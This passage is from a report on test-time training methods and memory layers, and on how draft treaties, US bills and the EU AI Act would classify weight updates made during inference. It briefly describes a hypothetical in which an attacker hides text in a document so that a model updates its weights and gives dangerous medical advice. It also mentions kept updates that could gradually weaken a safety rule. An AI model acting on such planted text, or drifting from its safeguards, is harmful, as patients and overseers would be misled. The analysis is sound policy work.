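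The gradient steps compress the text and lose details that seem irrelevant. In a test of finding a pass-key hidden in 128,000 tokens of unrelated text, the transformer with full attention succeeded 99 per cent of the time and TTT-E2E 6 per cent. Training is also slow, because the outer loop has to work backwards through the inner loop's gradient steps. On texts of 8,000 tokens, where most training happens, it took 3.4 times as long as training an ordinary transformer, although it was slightly faster on texts of 128,000 tokens.

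TTT-E2E's lead over full attention was largest early in the text and already existed in the first 1,000 tokens, before the model had taken any gradient step. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* suggests that an ordinary transformer's weights have to suit every later part of the text, while TTT-E2E's starting weights only need to suit the first batch because updates will adapt them to the rest. If so, part of the benefit comes from starting weights that the developer trained to be updated.

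#### Adding updates to an existing model

Feng, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *In-Place Test-Time Training*, wanted to add this ability to released models without training new ones from scratch. They change only the last matrix of the MLP, W, in every sixth layer. After each chunk of text, the update is

W ← W + η V̂ᵀZ,

where η is the learning rate, Z contains the MLP's intermediate activations for the chunk, which serve as keys, and V̂ contains the values to store under them. Unlike the delta rule, this update doesn't subtract what the matrix already returns for a key. The order of the additions therefore makes no difference to their sum, and the computer can work out the changes for all the chunks of a prompt at the same time. While it does so, there is a different version of W for every chunk. It would be hard to say which of them is "the model's weights" at that moment.

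The values in V̂ come partly from the tokens that follow each key. Suppose a text mentions "Ada Lovelace" and, several chunks later, "Ada" appears again. A layer that had stored "Lovelace" under "Ada" would raise the score of "Lovelace" as the next word, while storing "Ada" under "Ada" would not help predict it. Feng and colleagues prove a version of this under simplifying assumptions, chiefly that the vectors for different tokens hardly overlap.

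The method still needs further training before use, which took about 35 billion tokens for Qwen3-4B. Feng and colleagues compared the resulting model with one that had the same extra training but no updates, using RULER, a set of tests on finding and combining information in long texts. With the updates, accuracy rose from 74.3 to 78.7 per cent at 64,000 tokens and from 74.8 to 77.0 at 128,000, but fell slightly at 4,000, from 96.6 to 96.1. At 64,000 tokens, Llama-3.1-8B gained 2.1 points and Qwen3-14B gained 2.7. Because both models in each comparison had the same extra training, these differences are fairly good evidence that the updates themselves help with long texts. Feng and colleagues describe the added time and memory as negligible.

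#### One calculated change per prompt

TTT-NTP, Ouyang and colleagues' method, changes the same kind of matrix but uses a different target, the model's own internal state at the next token. It is also applied differently. The model first reads the whole prompt with its base weights. A program then calculates one change for each selected matrix from at most the last 8,192 tokens, applies the changes, and restores the original matrices after the model writes its answer.

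The calculation is a ridge regression, which finds the change that best reduces the squared error while also keeping the change small. The toy layer from the first section shows how it works. The layer had the weights (0.5, 1), and for the input (2, 1) it returned 2 when the target was 3, an error of 1. With one example, the ridge solution is

change = error × input / (input · input + λ),

where λ is the penalty on large changes and input · input is 2² + 1² = 5. With λ = 5, the change is (2, 1)/10 = (0.2, 0.1), and the new weights are (0.7, 1.1). These are exactly the weights that one gradient step produced earlier, although this time the program solved an equation and took no gradient step. A definition of training that mentioned only gradient descent would cover one of these calculations and miss the other.

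Ouyang and colleagues tested four models with between 0.6 and 8 billion parameters. TTT-NTP scored 2.9 to 4.1 points higher than the released models, averaged over RULER texts of 4,000 to 32,000 tokens. On 215 multiple-choice questions about real documents, Llama-3.1-8B improved from 25.6 to 31.2 per cent correct, or about 12 more right answers. The same extra training without weight updates during inference made three of the four models worse on RULER. Llama's average, for example, fell from 55.8 to 49.9 with the training alone but rose to 59.7 with TTT-NTP. Each model's average over five tests of general knowledge and common sense changed by about one point at most, though some individual scores changed more. Mistral-7B lost 3.8 points on one test, and Qwen3-4B gained 3 on another.

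In the same experiments, In-Place TTT scored below the released model on all four. This is weak evidence against In-Place TTT, because Ouyang and colleagues trained each model on only 0.1 to 2 billion extra tokens, while Feng and colleagues used 20 to 35 billion.

Ouyang and colleagues also tried qTTT, a method that takes 32 gradient steps on pieces of the prompt and needs no preparation of the model. It raised the average by 0.2 to 0.6 points on three models and lowered it by 4.7 on Mistral-7B. The pattern was the same for the attention-free transformer in TTT-E2E's introductory example, where updates helped a great deal if the outer loop had prepared the model for them, but only slightly otherwise. Updates made while reading seem to help a model much more when its developer has trained it to use them.

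#### Between a memory layer and fine-tuning

These designs resemble both memory layers and ordinary fine-tuning, in which a developer trains a finished model further and keeps the result. As in a memory layer, the changes happen automatically as the model reads, follow a rule fixed by the outer loop, and last only as long as the text or the answer. But the weights that change are in the released file and the model already uses them for other purposes, as is the case with fine-tuning. *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context* reflects both similarities. It interprets TTT-E2E as a recurrent network whose hidden state is a set of MLP weights, and also notes that the method can run on standard software for training ordinary transformers.

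The difference matters most if an operator saves the result. A saved matrix from a delta-rule layer records what the layer stored from one text, and it is separate from the weights in the released file. A saved MLP from TTT-E2E or In-Place TTT can replace the original MLP in that file. The file would then look like an ordinary fine-tuned model, and its format would not show that the training happened while the model was answering a user.

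### Reinforcement learning on a single problem

The methods described so far take between one and a few hundred steps on text that already exists. In reinforcement learning, a model produces its own attempts, a program scores them, and training makes the better ones more likely. AlphaProof, which reached silver-medal standard at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad, used reinforcement learning at test time. For each problem, it generated easier related problems and trained on them before attempting the original, according to *End-to-End Test-Time Training for Long Context*.

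In *Learning to Discover at Test Time*, Yuksekgonul, Koceja and colleagues (2026) train a model directly on the problem they want it to solve. Their method, TTT-Discover, requires a problem whose solutions can be given a numerical score, such as the speed of a program. They used gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. In each round, the model writes 512 attempts, a program scores them, and one gradient step adjusts the model. The next attempts build on promising earlier solutions. Over 50 rounds, the model makes 25,600 attempts averaging 16,000 tokens each, or about 410 million tokens in total. Yuksekgonul and colleagues put the cost at around $500 per problem.

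Only the best solution counts here, whereas ordinary reinforcement learning is designed to raise the average score. The training therefore weights each attempt in proportion to e^(βR), where R is its score and β controls how strongly the best attempts dominate. With β = 2, an attempt that scores 2 counts about 7.4 times as much as one that scores 1. A penalty also helps keep the model close to its original behaviour.

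The gradient steps train an adapter and leave gpt-oss-120b's own matrices unchanged. The adapter has a pair of thin matrices for each large one, and the model adds the product of the pair to the original matrix when it runs. For a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix, which holds 16 million numbers, an adapter of the rank used here (32) would hold 2 × 4,000 × 32 = 256,000 numbers. To restore the base weights, the operator only has to remove the adapter. As with Kimi K3, the hash of the base file would stay the same during the run, even though the model was in effect computing with different weights.

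Yuksekgonul and colleagues compared the method with the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the same model without training.

| Problem | Best human result | Frozen model | TTT-Discover |
|---|---|---|---|
| Erdős' minimum overlap problem (lower is better) | 0.380927 | 0.380906 | 0.380876 |
| First autocorrelation inequality (lower is better) | 1.50973 | 1.51004 | 1.50287 |
| Second autocorrelation inequality (higher is better) | 0.9015 | 0.9344 | 0.9591 |
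| TriMul program on an H100 chip, in microseconds | 1,371 | 5,390 | 1,161 |
| MLA program on an MI300X chip, in microseconds | 1,654 | 2,286 | 1,669 |

The first three problems come from mathematics, and the last two are competitions to write fast programs for AI chips. The clearest gain is in the TriMul competition, where the trained model's program ran 4.6 times as fast as the frozen model's and beat the best human entry. On the Erdős problem, the frozen model already beat the human record and accounts for about 40 per cent of the total improvement. On the second inequality, TTT-Discover fell short of the 0.961 that Google's AlphaEvolve had reached, and in the MLA competition it did not beat the best human entry.

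These comparisons probably overstate what the weight changes contributed, because TTT-Discover builds on its earlier solutions, whereas the frozen model started from scratch each time. OpenEvolve, a search program that reuses earlier solutions without any training, made the same number of attempts with the same frozen model. Its results on the two inequalities, 1.50719 and 0.9449, fell between those of the other two methods, so reuse alone may explain part of the gain. On the Erdős problem, however, OpenEvolve did worse than the frozen model's independent attempts. OpenEvolve was at a disadvantage because its prompts grew so long that many attempts ran out of room before the model had finished.

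When the run ends, TTT-Discover returns the best solution it found and no longer needs the adapter. An operator could save the adapter and try it on a related problem, but it might perform poorly. Yuksekgonul and colleagues point out that the trained model can score very low on average as long as it succeeds once. The solution remains usable after the base weights are restored. For example, anyone can run the TriMul program without the model that wrote it, or paste it into the prompt of a model whose weights have never changed.

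## What proposed bans and existing laws say about parameters and training

AI rules that mention parameters or training are usually either bans on an activity, such as training above a certain size, or disclosure laws, which allow the activity but require the developer to provide tests, reports or published documents. If a definition accidentally covers Kimi K3's memory layers, a ban could make an ordinary chatbot illegal, while a disclosure law would mostly create paperwork.

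Most of the drafters seem to have been thinking of models whose weights stay fixed during use. Applying their wording to memory-layer, restored and kept updates therefore requires interpretation, and they might reject some of the conclusions.

### MIRI's draft agreement

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, drafted an agreement under which a coalition led by the United States and China would limit AI training. They work at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which wants governments to halt the development of AI much smarter than humans until developers can make it safe. Their draft measures training in floating-point operations (FLOP), the individual calculations that a chip carries out:

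- Above 10^22 FLOP, the developer must report a training run in advance, and inspectors from both the United States and China must approve it in writing at the training site.
- Above 10^23 FLOP, the agreement bans post-training, which means any training run after a model's pre-training. Any training of a model that existed before the agreement also counts as post-training.
- Above 10^24 FLOP, the agreement bans all training runs.

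Article II defines a training run as any computational process that "optimizes an AI's parameters" by gradient-based or other search or learning methods. It describes parameters as "specifications of the propagation of information through a neural network" and gives weights and biases as examples. A bias is a number that a layer adds to its result. The definition doesn't set a minimum time that parameter changes must last, so it covers a change that lasts ten seconds as well as a permanent one.

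Updates that the operator keeps clearly fit the definition. If the weights of CodeBot, the hypothetical coding assistant, change whenever a user corrects a suggestion, a learning process is optimizing an AI's parameters. Temporary updates fit nearly as well. TTT-E2E takes gradient steps on weights from the released file, and the definition does not exclude updates that are undone when the operator reloads those weights before the next text. TTT-NTP solves an equation instead of taking gradient steps, but the phrase about other learning methods probably covers it. TTT-Discover fits most easily because it uses reinforcement learning, which the definition lists.

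Memory-layer updates are harder to classify. On a literal reading, the definition covers them, although the drafters probably did not intend this. The matrix in a delta-rule layer determines how a query becomes an output, so it fits the explanation of "parameters", and Song and Chen describe updates to it as gradient descent. A lawyer for Moonshot could reply that "an AI's parameters" are the numbers in the model file and that the matrix is only a temporary value. The lawyer could also dispute the word "optimizes", because a correction at β = 2 does not reduce the error. This would not help Kimi K3 much, since standard Kimi Delta Attention uses a narrower range of β.

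Another definition in Article II suggests what they did intend. It covers "methods used to create frontier models" but excludes methods that do not change a trained model's parameters, "such as prompting". This exemption does not formally limit what counts as a training run, but it is based on the assumption that prompting does not change parameters. In Kimi K3, a prompt changes the matrices in 69 layers. If those matrices are parameters, prompting Kimi K3 no longer fits the exemption's description.

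*A Tentative Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, a web version of Scher and colleagues' agreement from If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies, uses the same definition of a training run. Its *Article VIII* restricts research that improves the "methods used to create frontier models", including AI architectures, if the improvements would make models more capable or more efficient to develop, deploy or use. Research on a better memory layer would therefore probably be monitored or banned, even if the layer's updates never counted as training. Scher and colleagues' version of the article is narrower and covers training methods that would significantly move general-purpose AI toward superintelligence or dramatically reduce the computation needed to get there.

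In a footnote to the web version of Article VIII, the drafters acknowledge that AlphaGo, the Go-playing program of 2016, does not fit cleanly into the modern sequence of pre-training, post-training and inference (running a finished model). They therefore knew that the sequence has exceptions, but their example is an old system.

### How many answers add up to a training run

Even if every answer counts as a training run, the agreement requires nothing of the operator unless the run is large enough. Consider a model with 3 billion parameters, one of the sizes in the TTT-E2E experiments, that reads a text of 128,000 tokens. A common estimate for training is 6 operations per parameter per token: 2 for the forward pass and 4 for working backwards to find the gradient. The text then costs

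6 × 3,000,000,000 × 128,000 ≈ 2.3 × 10^15 FLOP.

This is an upper bound, because most designs update only some of the layers, and the figure includes the forward pass, which a model with frozen weights would also need. The 10^22 threshold is still about 4.3 million times higher, so the operator would not have to report anything.

TTT-Discover uses far more computation, but still only about 1/34 of the threshold. It uses 410 million tokens per problem and a 120-billion-parameter model, so the same formula gives 6 × 120 billion × 410 million ≈ 3 × 10^20 FLOP. This estimate is also too high, because gpt-oss-120b uses only a small part of its parameters for each token.

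The answer changes if a whole deployment counts as one training run. The 3-billion-parameter model would then reach 10^22 FLOP, where approval is required, after about 4.3 million texts, and the 10^23 limit on post-training after about 43 million. Scher and colleagues estimate that a run of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 Nvidia H100 AI chips about one week. At that rate, a service that ran test-time training continuously on 16 of these chips would need approval after about a week and would break the ban after about ten weeks.

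Article IV sets the limits, but neither it nor its notes define where one training run ends and the next begins. The drafters probably did not intend to count all the texts in a deployment as one run, because the developer must hand over all the training data before starting a run above 10^22 FLOP, and here that data would be texts that users have not yet written. Scher and colleagues also want people to be able to keep using existing services such as ChatGPT. And when every text starts from the same base weights, what the model learns from one does not carry over to the next, so there is little reason to add up the computation.

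Under Article II, unauthorized AI development above the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." If a court or inspector read the texts together, this presumption could apply to a customer-service chatbot whose operator guessed wrong about the rule.

Kept updates are different because each builds on the previous one. If every update counted as a separate run, a company could train a model far beyond 10^23 FLOP in 50 million small steps without reporting any of them. The draft partly guards against this by restricting research on training methods "specifically optimized to evade" the limits. But that rule covers research and depends on its purpose, so a company that improved its product with customer feedback could truthfully say it was not trying to evade anything.

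For memory layers, it is also unclear which operations to count. A delta-rule step on one of Kimi K3's 128 × 128 matrices takes about 65,000 operations. Half compute what the matrix returns for the key, and half calculate and subtract the correction. If each of the 69 layers had 100 such matrices, the updates would take about 450 million operations per token. Counting the whole forward pass as the "training run" could instead give as many as 5.6 trillion operations per token (2 × 2.8 trillion), about 12,000 times as many. A deployment could reach 10^22 FLOP after about 1.8 billion tokens under the larger count, but would need about 22 trillion under the smaller one. Either count is negligible for a single answer, so the choice matters only if operations are summed across answers.

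Scher and colleagues write elsewhere that their framework focuses on preventing training and that controls on inference would have to be more invasive. They also warn that a future innovation could seriously endanger the agreement if it got far more out of the computation spent on inference or fine-tuning. Test-time training may be such an innovation, although its measured gains so far are mostly modest. The verification rules also require inspectors to distinguish permitted inference from prohibited training, and a model that trains during inference does both.

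The draft allows its technical body to propose changes to the definitions and exempt activities that the body's director considers safe, but each member of the Executive Council, initially the United States and China, can veto the change. The coalition could therefore exempt memory layers without renegotiating the agreement if neither government objected.

### Bans on AI that improves AI

A ban can also target AI improvement without referring to parameters. *A Narrow Path*, the campaign group ControlAI's 2024 plan for preventing superintelligence, includes the condition "no AIs improving AIs". This condition applies to "found systems", which developers find by mathematical optimization rather than write line by line. Nearly all useful modern AI, including ChatGPT, is a found system because gradient descent finds its weights.

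Under this condition, an AI may not play a major role in the research or development of better AIs. An assistant may still correct a programmer's typos, but a language model may not train itself by optimizing its own parameters. The self-training example nearly describes a test-time-training layer. The fixed part of the network, found by gradient descent, supplies what the layer's small model learns from, so on a literal reading one found system is improving another.

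CodeBot's permanent updates may be easier to defend because people and ordinary software do the improving. Human users supply the corrections, and a program that humans wrote applies them to the weights. On this reading, the condition could cover a change that disappears after one text but not one that lasts for months.

Interpreting the condition by its purpose gives a more sensible result. It is meant to keep feedback loops, in which AIs build better AIs, slow enough for people to supervise. The memory in Kimi K3 does not start such a loop, because it cannot rewrite its update rule and normally resets to the same values for each new text. But a court or inspector would have to consider the condition's purpose as well as the slogan to reach that conclusion.

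ControlAI's more recent wording mostly avoids the difficulty. According to *The Direct Institutional Plan*, its policy briefs for individual countries call for a ban on "superintelligence precursors such as automated AI research and hacking." Reading a user's document is not AI research, even if a memory layer takes gradient steps during the reading. The ban might still cover TTT-Discover, which wrote a fast program for AI chips that could speed up other AI systems. If so, it would also cover OpenEvolve, which used a frozen model for the same task. The ban would apply to the same work whether or not any weights change.

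Scientists from several countries, including winners of the Turing Award, computing's highest prize, proposed a similar limit in 2024. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025) describes the limit as barring any AI from improving itself or another AI "without explicit human approval and assistance," and notes that the criteria for meaningful approval remain unclear.

The answer for all three kinds of update depends on those criteria. If every improvement needs approval in advance, models with memory layers cannot comply, because nobody could approve each of the 34,500 gradient steps in a 500-token answer from Kimi K3. If a developer can approve an update rule once, before release, memory-layer and restored updates comply easily, but so do kept updates that continue for years. Scientists who worry about uncontrolled self-improvement would presumably want something in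 between, such as fresh approval after a certain amount of change.

The word "improve" also covers more than changes to weights. A strict reading would include in-context learning, even in a plain transformer, and would therefore cover nearly every language model in use. The ban Representative Khanna wants on AI that can improve itself without human input would also need to address what counts as an improvement and how much human input is enough.

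### The self-modification clause in the Senate bill

The *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* (S. 2938), a bill that Senators Hawley and Blumenthal introduced in the U.S. Congress, defines artificial superintelligence as AI that can operate autonomously for long periods in pursuit of broad objectives, matches or exceeds human ability in most areas, and can "independently modify or enhance its own functions". A system that could easily be modified to have all three characteristics also meets the definition. The bill does not ban AI that can modify its own functions.

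The clause refers to functions, not weights, and covers only changes that could plausibly circumvent human control. Kimi K3's memory updates change what some of its layers compute, but they follow a rule that Moonshot fixed in advance, and nothing in the update itself helps the model escape supervision. Updates that are kept could come closer to what the clause covers if they gradually weakened a safety rule. Even then, the main consequence would be study, through a testing programme that the bill would set up in the Department of Energy. The programme would help Congress assess whether AI could reach superintelligence and would propose options for dealing with it.

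The bill's binding duties apply to anyone who designs, produces, owns or "substantially modifies" a system whose original training used more than 10^26 operations. They must take part in the programme and may not release the system unless they do. The fine is at least $1 million a day.

The bill's definition of a developer could cover temporary updates by accident. It includes a person who substantially modifies a system by "taking steps to initiate a training run", but the bill does not define a training run. If producing an answer counts as one, a company that hosts someone else's large model and switches on test-time training might become a developer with duties of its own. The updates would still have to amount to a substantial modification, and a change that lasts for one text probably does not. The 10^26 threshold is too high for test-time training to make a small model count as a large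 one. The 3-billion-parameter model would have to process about 43 billion texts of 128,000 tokens to reach it.

The bill also lets the Secretary of Energy request "model weights or other adjustable parameters". This phrase fits a memory matrix better than most statutory wording does, because the matrix is designed to be adjusted. The starting values would be easy to supply because they come with the model. The changed values would be harder to supply, because a busy service creates a different set for each conversation and each set contains traces of what a user wrote. The Secretary could request only material that the programme needs, which would probably exclude most of the changed values.

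In February 2026, AGORA, a database of AI laws and policies, listed the *Artificial Intelligence Risk Evaluation Act of 2025* as proposed but not enacted.

### Definitions of weights in American disclosure rules

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed in 2023 and President Trump revoked in January 2025, defined a model weight as "a numerical parameter within an AI model" that helps determine the model's outputs. The definition did not mention training or permanence. An entry in one of Kimi K3's memory matrices would fit it, because the entry is a number inside the model that affects the output. A strict reader might even include the keys and values in a transformer's cache, although few engineers would call them parameters.

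The order required companies developing very large models to tell the government who possessed the weights and how the companies were protecting them. It did not ban changes to weights. If weights included those in memory layers, a company might have had to explain how it protected millions of short-lived matrices as well as the main model file. The rule was presumably meant to prevent theft of the model, which a thief could not run with only the matrices from one conversation.

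California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), enacted in 2025, defines a model weight slightly differently, as a numerical parameter that is "adjusted through training" and helps determine how inputs become outputs. The added training condition appears to exclude temporary values, though it may not exclude those in a test-time-training layer. The developer's training sets the layer's starting matrix, W_0, so W_0 is a weight. Whether the matrix is still a weight after a hundred tokens depends on whether the inner loop counts as training, which the Act does not settle.

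SB 53 covers models trained with more than 10^26 operations. The total includes the original training and any later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning or "other material modifications" that the developer applies. Memory-layer updates do not fit this list well, because the developer sets the update rule once, before release, and the changes then happen whenever someone uses the model. Updates that a developer runs and keeps on its own service fit better and could count towards the total.

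A developer must also publish a transparency report when it deploys a new frontier model or a "substantially modified version" of an existing one. It would be unreasonable to require a new report every time a conversation changes a model's parameters. A model that has learned from its users for six months is more likely to qualify as substantially modified, but the Act does not specify how much change requires a new report. A developer could also argue that no new report is due because it deployed the model only once.

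### Planned learning under the EU AI Act

The European Union's AI Act, adopted in 2024, deals more directly with systems that learn in use. It distinguishes between models and systems. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* calls this distinction "somewhat artificial" and describes a model as essentially a set of weights that becomes one component of a usable system. This is LawAI's interpretation, since the Act defines a general-purpose model by how generally capable it is and does not mention weights in that definition.

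The Act's definition of an AI system allows for "adaptiveness after deployment", which the preamble describes as a capacity for self-learning that lets the system change while in use. All three kinds of update could fit this description. But adaptiveness is optional, so a system can meet the definition without it, and learning after deployment does not in itself break any rule.

The term "substantial modification" matters more, because a high-risk system may need a new assessment after such a change. High-risk systems include some used in recruitment and education. A substantial modification is a change after release that the provider did not plan in the original assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. Under the Act, if a high-risk system continues to learn, changes that the provider determined and documented in advance do not count as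 substantial modifications.

Under this rule, whether an update was planned matters more than how long it lasts. A provider who documents a memory layer before release has planned its updates, so they are not a substantial modification. The same can be true of updates that are kept, if the provider specified in advance what would change and how. A company might instead add TTT-NTP to a finished recruitment system without a new assessment. If the changes made the system less accurate than the law requires, they could be a substantial modification even though the program restores the original matrices after every answer.

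The EU AI Act presumes that general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 FLOP pose a systemic risk, which brings extra duties. Its preamble describes the computation that counts toward this threshold as work to improve the model "prior to deployment". This suggests that gradient steps taken while answering users do not count, even if the resulting parameter changes are saved.

Under the European Commission's guidelines of July 2025, a company that modifies someone else's general-purpose model takes on a provider's duties, as a rule of thumb, if the modification uses more than a third of the computation that went into training the original. For a 3-billion-parameter model that originally took 10^23 FLOP, a third is about 3.3 × 10^22 FLOP, roughly the computation used to process 14 million texts of 128,000 tokens each. As with MIRI's draft, whether a large service crosses the threshold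 depends on whether the computation is added up across texts, but crossing it would bring documentation duties rather than a ban.

The table gives the most literal reading of each text. It ignores size thresholds, which would exclude most individual answers.

| Text | Main effect | Memory-layer update | Restored update | Kept update |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MIRI's draft agreement | Ban above set limits | Covered, probably by accident | Covered | Covered |
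| *A Narrow Path* | Ban | Possibly covered by accident | Possibly covered by accident | Depends on who does the improving |
| 2024 red line on self-improvement | Ban | Depends on what counts as approval | Depends on what counts as approval | Depends on what counts as approval |
| S. 2938 | Testing and disclosure | No specific rule | No specific rule, but may count as a training run | Covered if substantial |
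| Executive Order 14110 (revoked) | Reporting | Matrix counts as weights, by accident | Changed numbers count as weights | Changed numbers count as weights |
| SB 53 | Disclosure | Unclear | Unclear | Covered if substantial |
| EU AI Act, high-risk systems | Assessment and documentation | Not a substantial modification if planned | Not a substantial modification if planned | Not a substantial modification if planned |

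Disclosure laws can still produce odd results when they mention weights. SB 53 requires developers to report certain critical safety incidents to the state, including unauthorized modification of a frontier model's weights that results in death or injury. Suppose an attacker hides text in a document, and a frontier model with test-time training reads it, updates its weights, and gives dangerous medical advice as a result. If a patient is hurt, the developer may have to report the incident because the attacker's text changed the weights. If the same text led an ordinary transformer to give the same advice through its KV cache, no weights would have changed, and the developer would have to report the injury only if it met another of the Act's definitions of an incident.

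## The view that temporary updates are activations under another name

If a legislature banned models that change their own weights, Moonshot's lawyers could argue that the matrices in Kimi K3's memory layers are activations. A gradient step produces them, but the network computes them from the user's text, as it does every other temporary number. On this view, the rule would not cover memory-layer updates, so it would need no exemption for them.

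This argument is a reconstruction from definitions and theorems by researchers who were describing architectures, not interpreting statutes. They might not accept its legal conclusion.

### What designers call the changing matrix

Sun and colleagues, who designed the TTT layer, describe any sequence-processing layer in terms of its starting state, its rule for updating that state, and its rule for producing an output. In these terms, W has the same role in a TTT layer as the KV cache in a transformer or the list of activations in an older recurrent network, so they call it a hidden state. Their sample code registers the matrices that produce keys, values and queries as network parameters, but does not register W.

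Some later work follows this usage. *ParaTTT* uses "parameter" for the part of the memory that the developer trained and "recurrent state" for the part that changes with the text. Song and Chen also distinguish the memory's state from the parameters that produce its keys and values.

Other researchers use the words differently. *Fast Spatial Memory with Elastic Test-Time Training* (2026) describes fast weights as adaptable parameters. *Linear Attention Architectures* (2026) describes the matrix as either a compressed record of past keys and values or a set of fast weights, and treats the two descriptions as equivalent. A court that looked up the technical meaning of "parameter" would find support for both sides, so the view needs an argument that does not depend on terminology.

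### Gradient steps that add up to attention

The mathematics provides a better argument. Suppose the layer starts at W = 0 and computes every token's gradient there, without using the updates from earlier tokens. The gradient 2(Wk − v)kᵀ then becomes −2vkᵀ, because Wk is zero. With a learning rate of 1/2, each step adds vkᵀ to the matrix, so after t tokens

W_t = v_1k_1ᵀ + … + v_tk_tᵀ.

For a query q, the layer returns

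W_tq = v_1(k_1 · q) + … + v_t(k_t · q).

The layer compares the query with every earlier key and adds up the values in proportion to the matches. This is linear attention, and Sun and colleagues state the equivalence as a theorem. They also checked it by training two models of 125 million parameters, one with linear attention and one with this TTT layer. Both had a perplexity of 15.23.

In the two-token example, token A has the key (1, 0) and the value (0, 1), and token B has the key (0.6, 0.8) and the value (1, 0). Adding [[0, 0], [1, 0]] and [[0.6, 0.8], [0, 0]] gives the matrix that the layer reached earlier with both tokens in one batch:

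W = [[0.6, 0.8], [1, 0]].

For the query (0.6, 0.8), this matrix returns (1, 0.6). A programmer could instead discard the matrix and keep the two key-value pairs in a cache. The query's overlap is 0.6 with key A and 1 with key B, so the cache returns 0.6 × (0, 1) + 1 × (1, 0) = (1, 0.6), the same answer. An inspector might describe the first program as training a small model and the second as remembering two tokens. Banning one and allowing the other would be strange, because they give the same output for every input.

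Taking the steps one after another gives a different matrix, [[0.6, 0.8], [0.64, −0.48]], because the layer computes B's error after storing A. Li, Han and colleagues (2026) write out both rules in *DeltaTTT*. Computing each gradient at the latest matrix gives DeltaNet, and computing them all at the starting matrix gives linear attention. Kimi K3 and the Qwen models use gated versions of the DeltaNet rule, so the theorem does not apply to them directly.

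A cache can still reproduce the sequential result if it stores a corrected value for B. Before B arrives, the matrix already returns (0, 0.6) for B's key. The layer only needs to add the difference between B's value and this, which is (1, −0.6). If the cache stores (0, 1) under key A and (1, −0.6) under key B, then a query of (1, 0) returns

1 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (1, −0.6) = (0.6, 0.64),

exactly what the sequential matrix returns. A gate only shrinks the older entries. An operator could therefore run a delta-rule layer from a list of keys and corrected values, though the list would grow with the text and lose the main advantage of a fixed-size memory.

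The choice of loss also matters. *Linearizing Vision Transformer with Test-Time Training* (2026) points out that a single linear layer with an inner-product loss reduces to linear attention. That loss is −v · (Wk), which is low when the prediction points in the same direction as the value. Its gradient, −vkᵀ, does not depend on W, so taking the steps sequentially or simultaneously gives the same matrix.

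### Ordinary attention as a kind of learning

Sun and colleagues' second theorem shows that a TTT layer can give exactly the same outputs as the self-attention in ordinary transformers. This layer uses a non-parametric learner, which keeps its training data and consults it for each prediction, whereas a parametric learner compresses the data into a fixed set of numbers. The learner is the Nadaraya-Watson estimator, which predicts an average of the stored answers, with more weight on the examples most similar to the new one. The outputs match if the similarity between a key k and a query q is e^(k · q).

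For the query (0.6, 0.8), the similarities to tokens A and B are e^0.6 ≈ 1.82 and e^1 ≈ 2.72. Their shares of the total are about 40 and 60 per cent, so the layer returns 0.4 × (0, 1) + 0.6 × (1, 0) = (0.6, 0.4). "Training" this learner means adding another key and value to the cache.

If a TTT layer trains itself, then every transformer does too, in the same sense. Few people would say that a ban on self-training covers an ordinary chatbot's KV cache, so the theorem gives some reason to exclude memory layers from the ban too. But the theorem only shows that memory layers and KV caches are alike, so someone could equally conclude that both are learning, and that prompting an ordinary transformer amounts to changing its weights.

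### Memories with several layers

The exact equivalence with linear attention needs a memory that is a single matrix, unlike the multi-layer memories in Titans and TTT-MLP. Liu, Elflein and colleagues (2026), in *Test-Time Training with KV Binding Is Secretly Linear Attention*, extend the result to such memories, provided that the last layer is linear and has no bias. Let φ_i(x) be what the memory's earlier layers compute from x just before token i's gradient step. After token t, the output for a query q is

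(W_0 + g_0φ_0(k_0)ᵀ + … + g_tφ_t(k_t)ᵀ) φ_(t+1)(q).

W_0 is the last layer's starting matrix, and each g is an error signal that takes the place of a value. The expression has the same form as the sum in the single-matrix case. Adding momentum, as in Titans, changes only the g terms.

The subscripts on φ reveal a weakness in this argument. Gradient steps also change the memory's earlier layers, so those layers transform each key with the weights they had when they processed it, and the query with their latest weights. The formula turns the changes to the last layer into a sum, but the changes to the earlier layers remain inside φ. The memory becomes true linear attention only if those layers stay fixed.

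Liu and colleagues tried fixing them in a 760-million-parameter language model that used LaCT, a TTT design that updates its memory in large chunks. Perplexity improved from 16.43 to 15.93. They then removed the other complications one by one until only standard linear attention remained. Perplexity rose to 16.80, about 2 per cent worse than the original and 5 per cent worse than the best version, but the layer processed 124.6 million tokens per second instead of 4.3 million. For this model, an operation that few people would call training could replace the inner loop with only a small loss in perplexity. Liu and colleagues expect their theorems to apply to Titans but have not tested this.

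Their other experiments cast doubt on whether the inner loop works by learning. They reversed the sign of every inner gradient step and retrained the model from scratch. The steps then increased the inner loss, but perplexity improved slightly, to 16.19. When they gave a normally trained model extra inner steps during use, the inner loss fell but the model's results got worse. MIRI's draft agreement covers processes that "optimize" parameters, and it is unclear what the reversed model is optimizing while it answers.

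This result may not apply to Kimi K3. LaCT uses an inner-product loss, so reversing the gradient is the same as storing −v instead of v, and the outer loop can train the rest of the network to compensate. In a delta-rule layer, a reversed step would enlarge what the matrix already returns for a key instead of removing it. Sun and colleagues also found that each step lowered the reconstruction loss, which shows that the inner loop can work as intended, even if that is not always why the model performs well.

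Li and colleagues found that making each step depend on the previous ones can be harmful. They trained models of about 0.5 billion parameters with a multi-layer memory. The models found a hidden piece of information 28 per cent of the time when the memory computed gradients at its latest weights, and 38 per cent of the time when it computed them all at the starting weights. But their own design, which gives each layer of the memory a separate delta rule, also uses the latest weights and reached 50 per cent. Among single-matrix memories, DeltaNet recalls stored associations better than linear attention. The sequential corrections that distinguish these layers from linear attention are therefore often useful, which makes it harder to argue that calling the process learning is only a choice of words.

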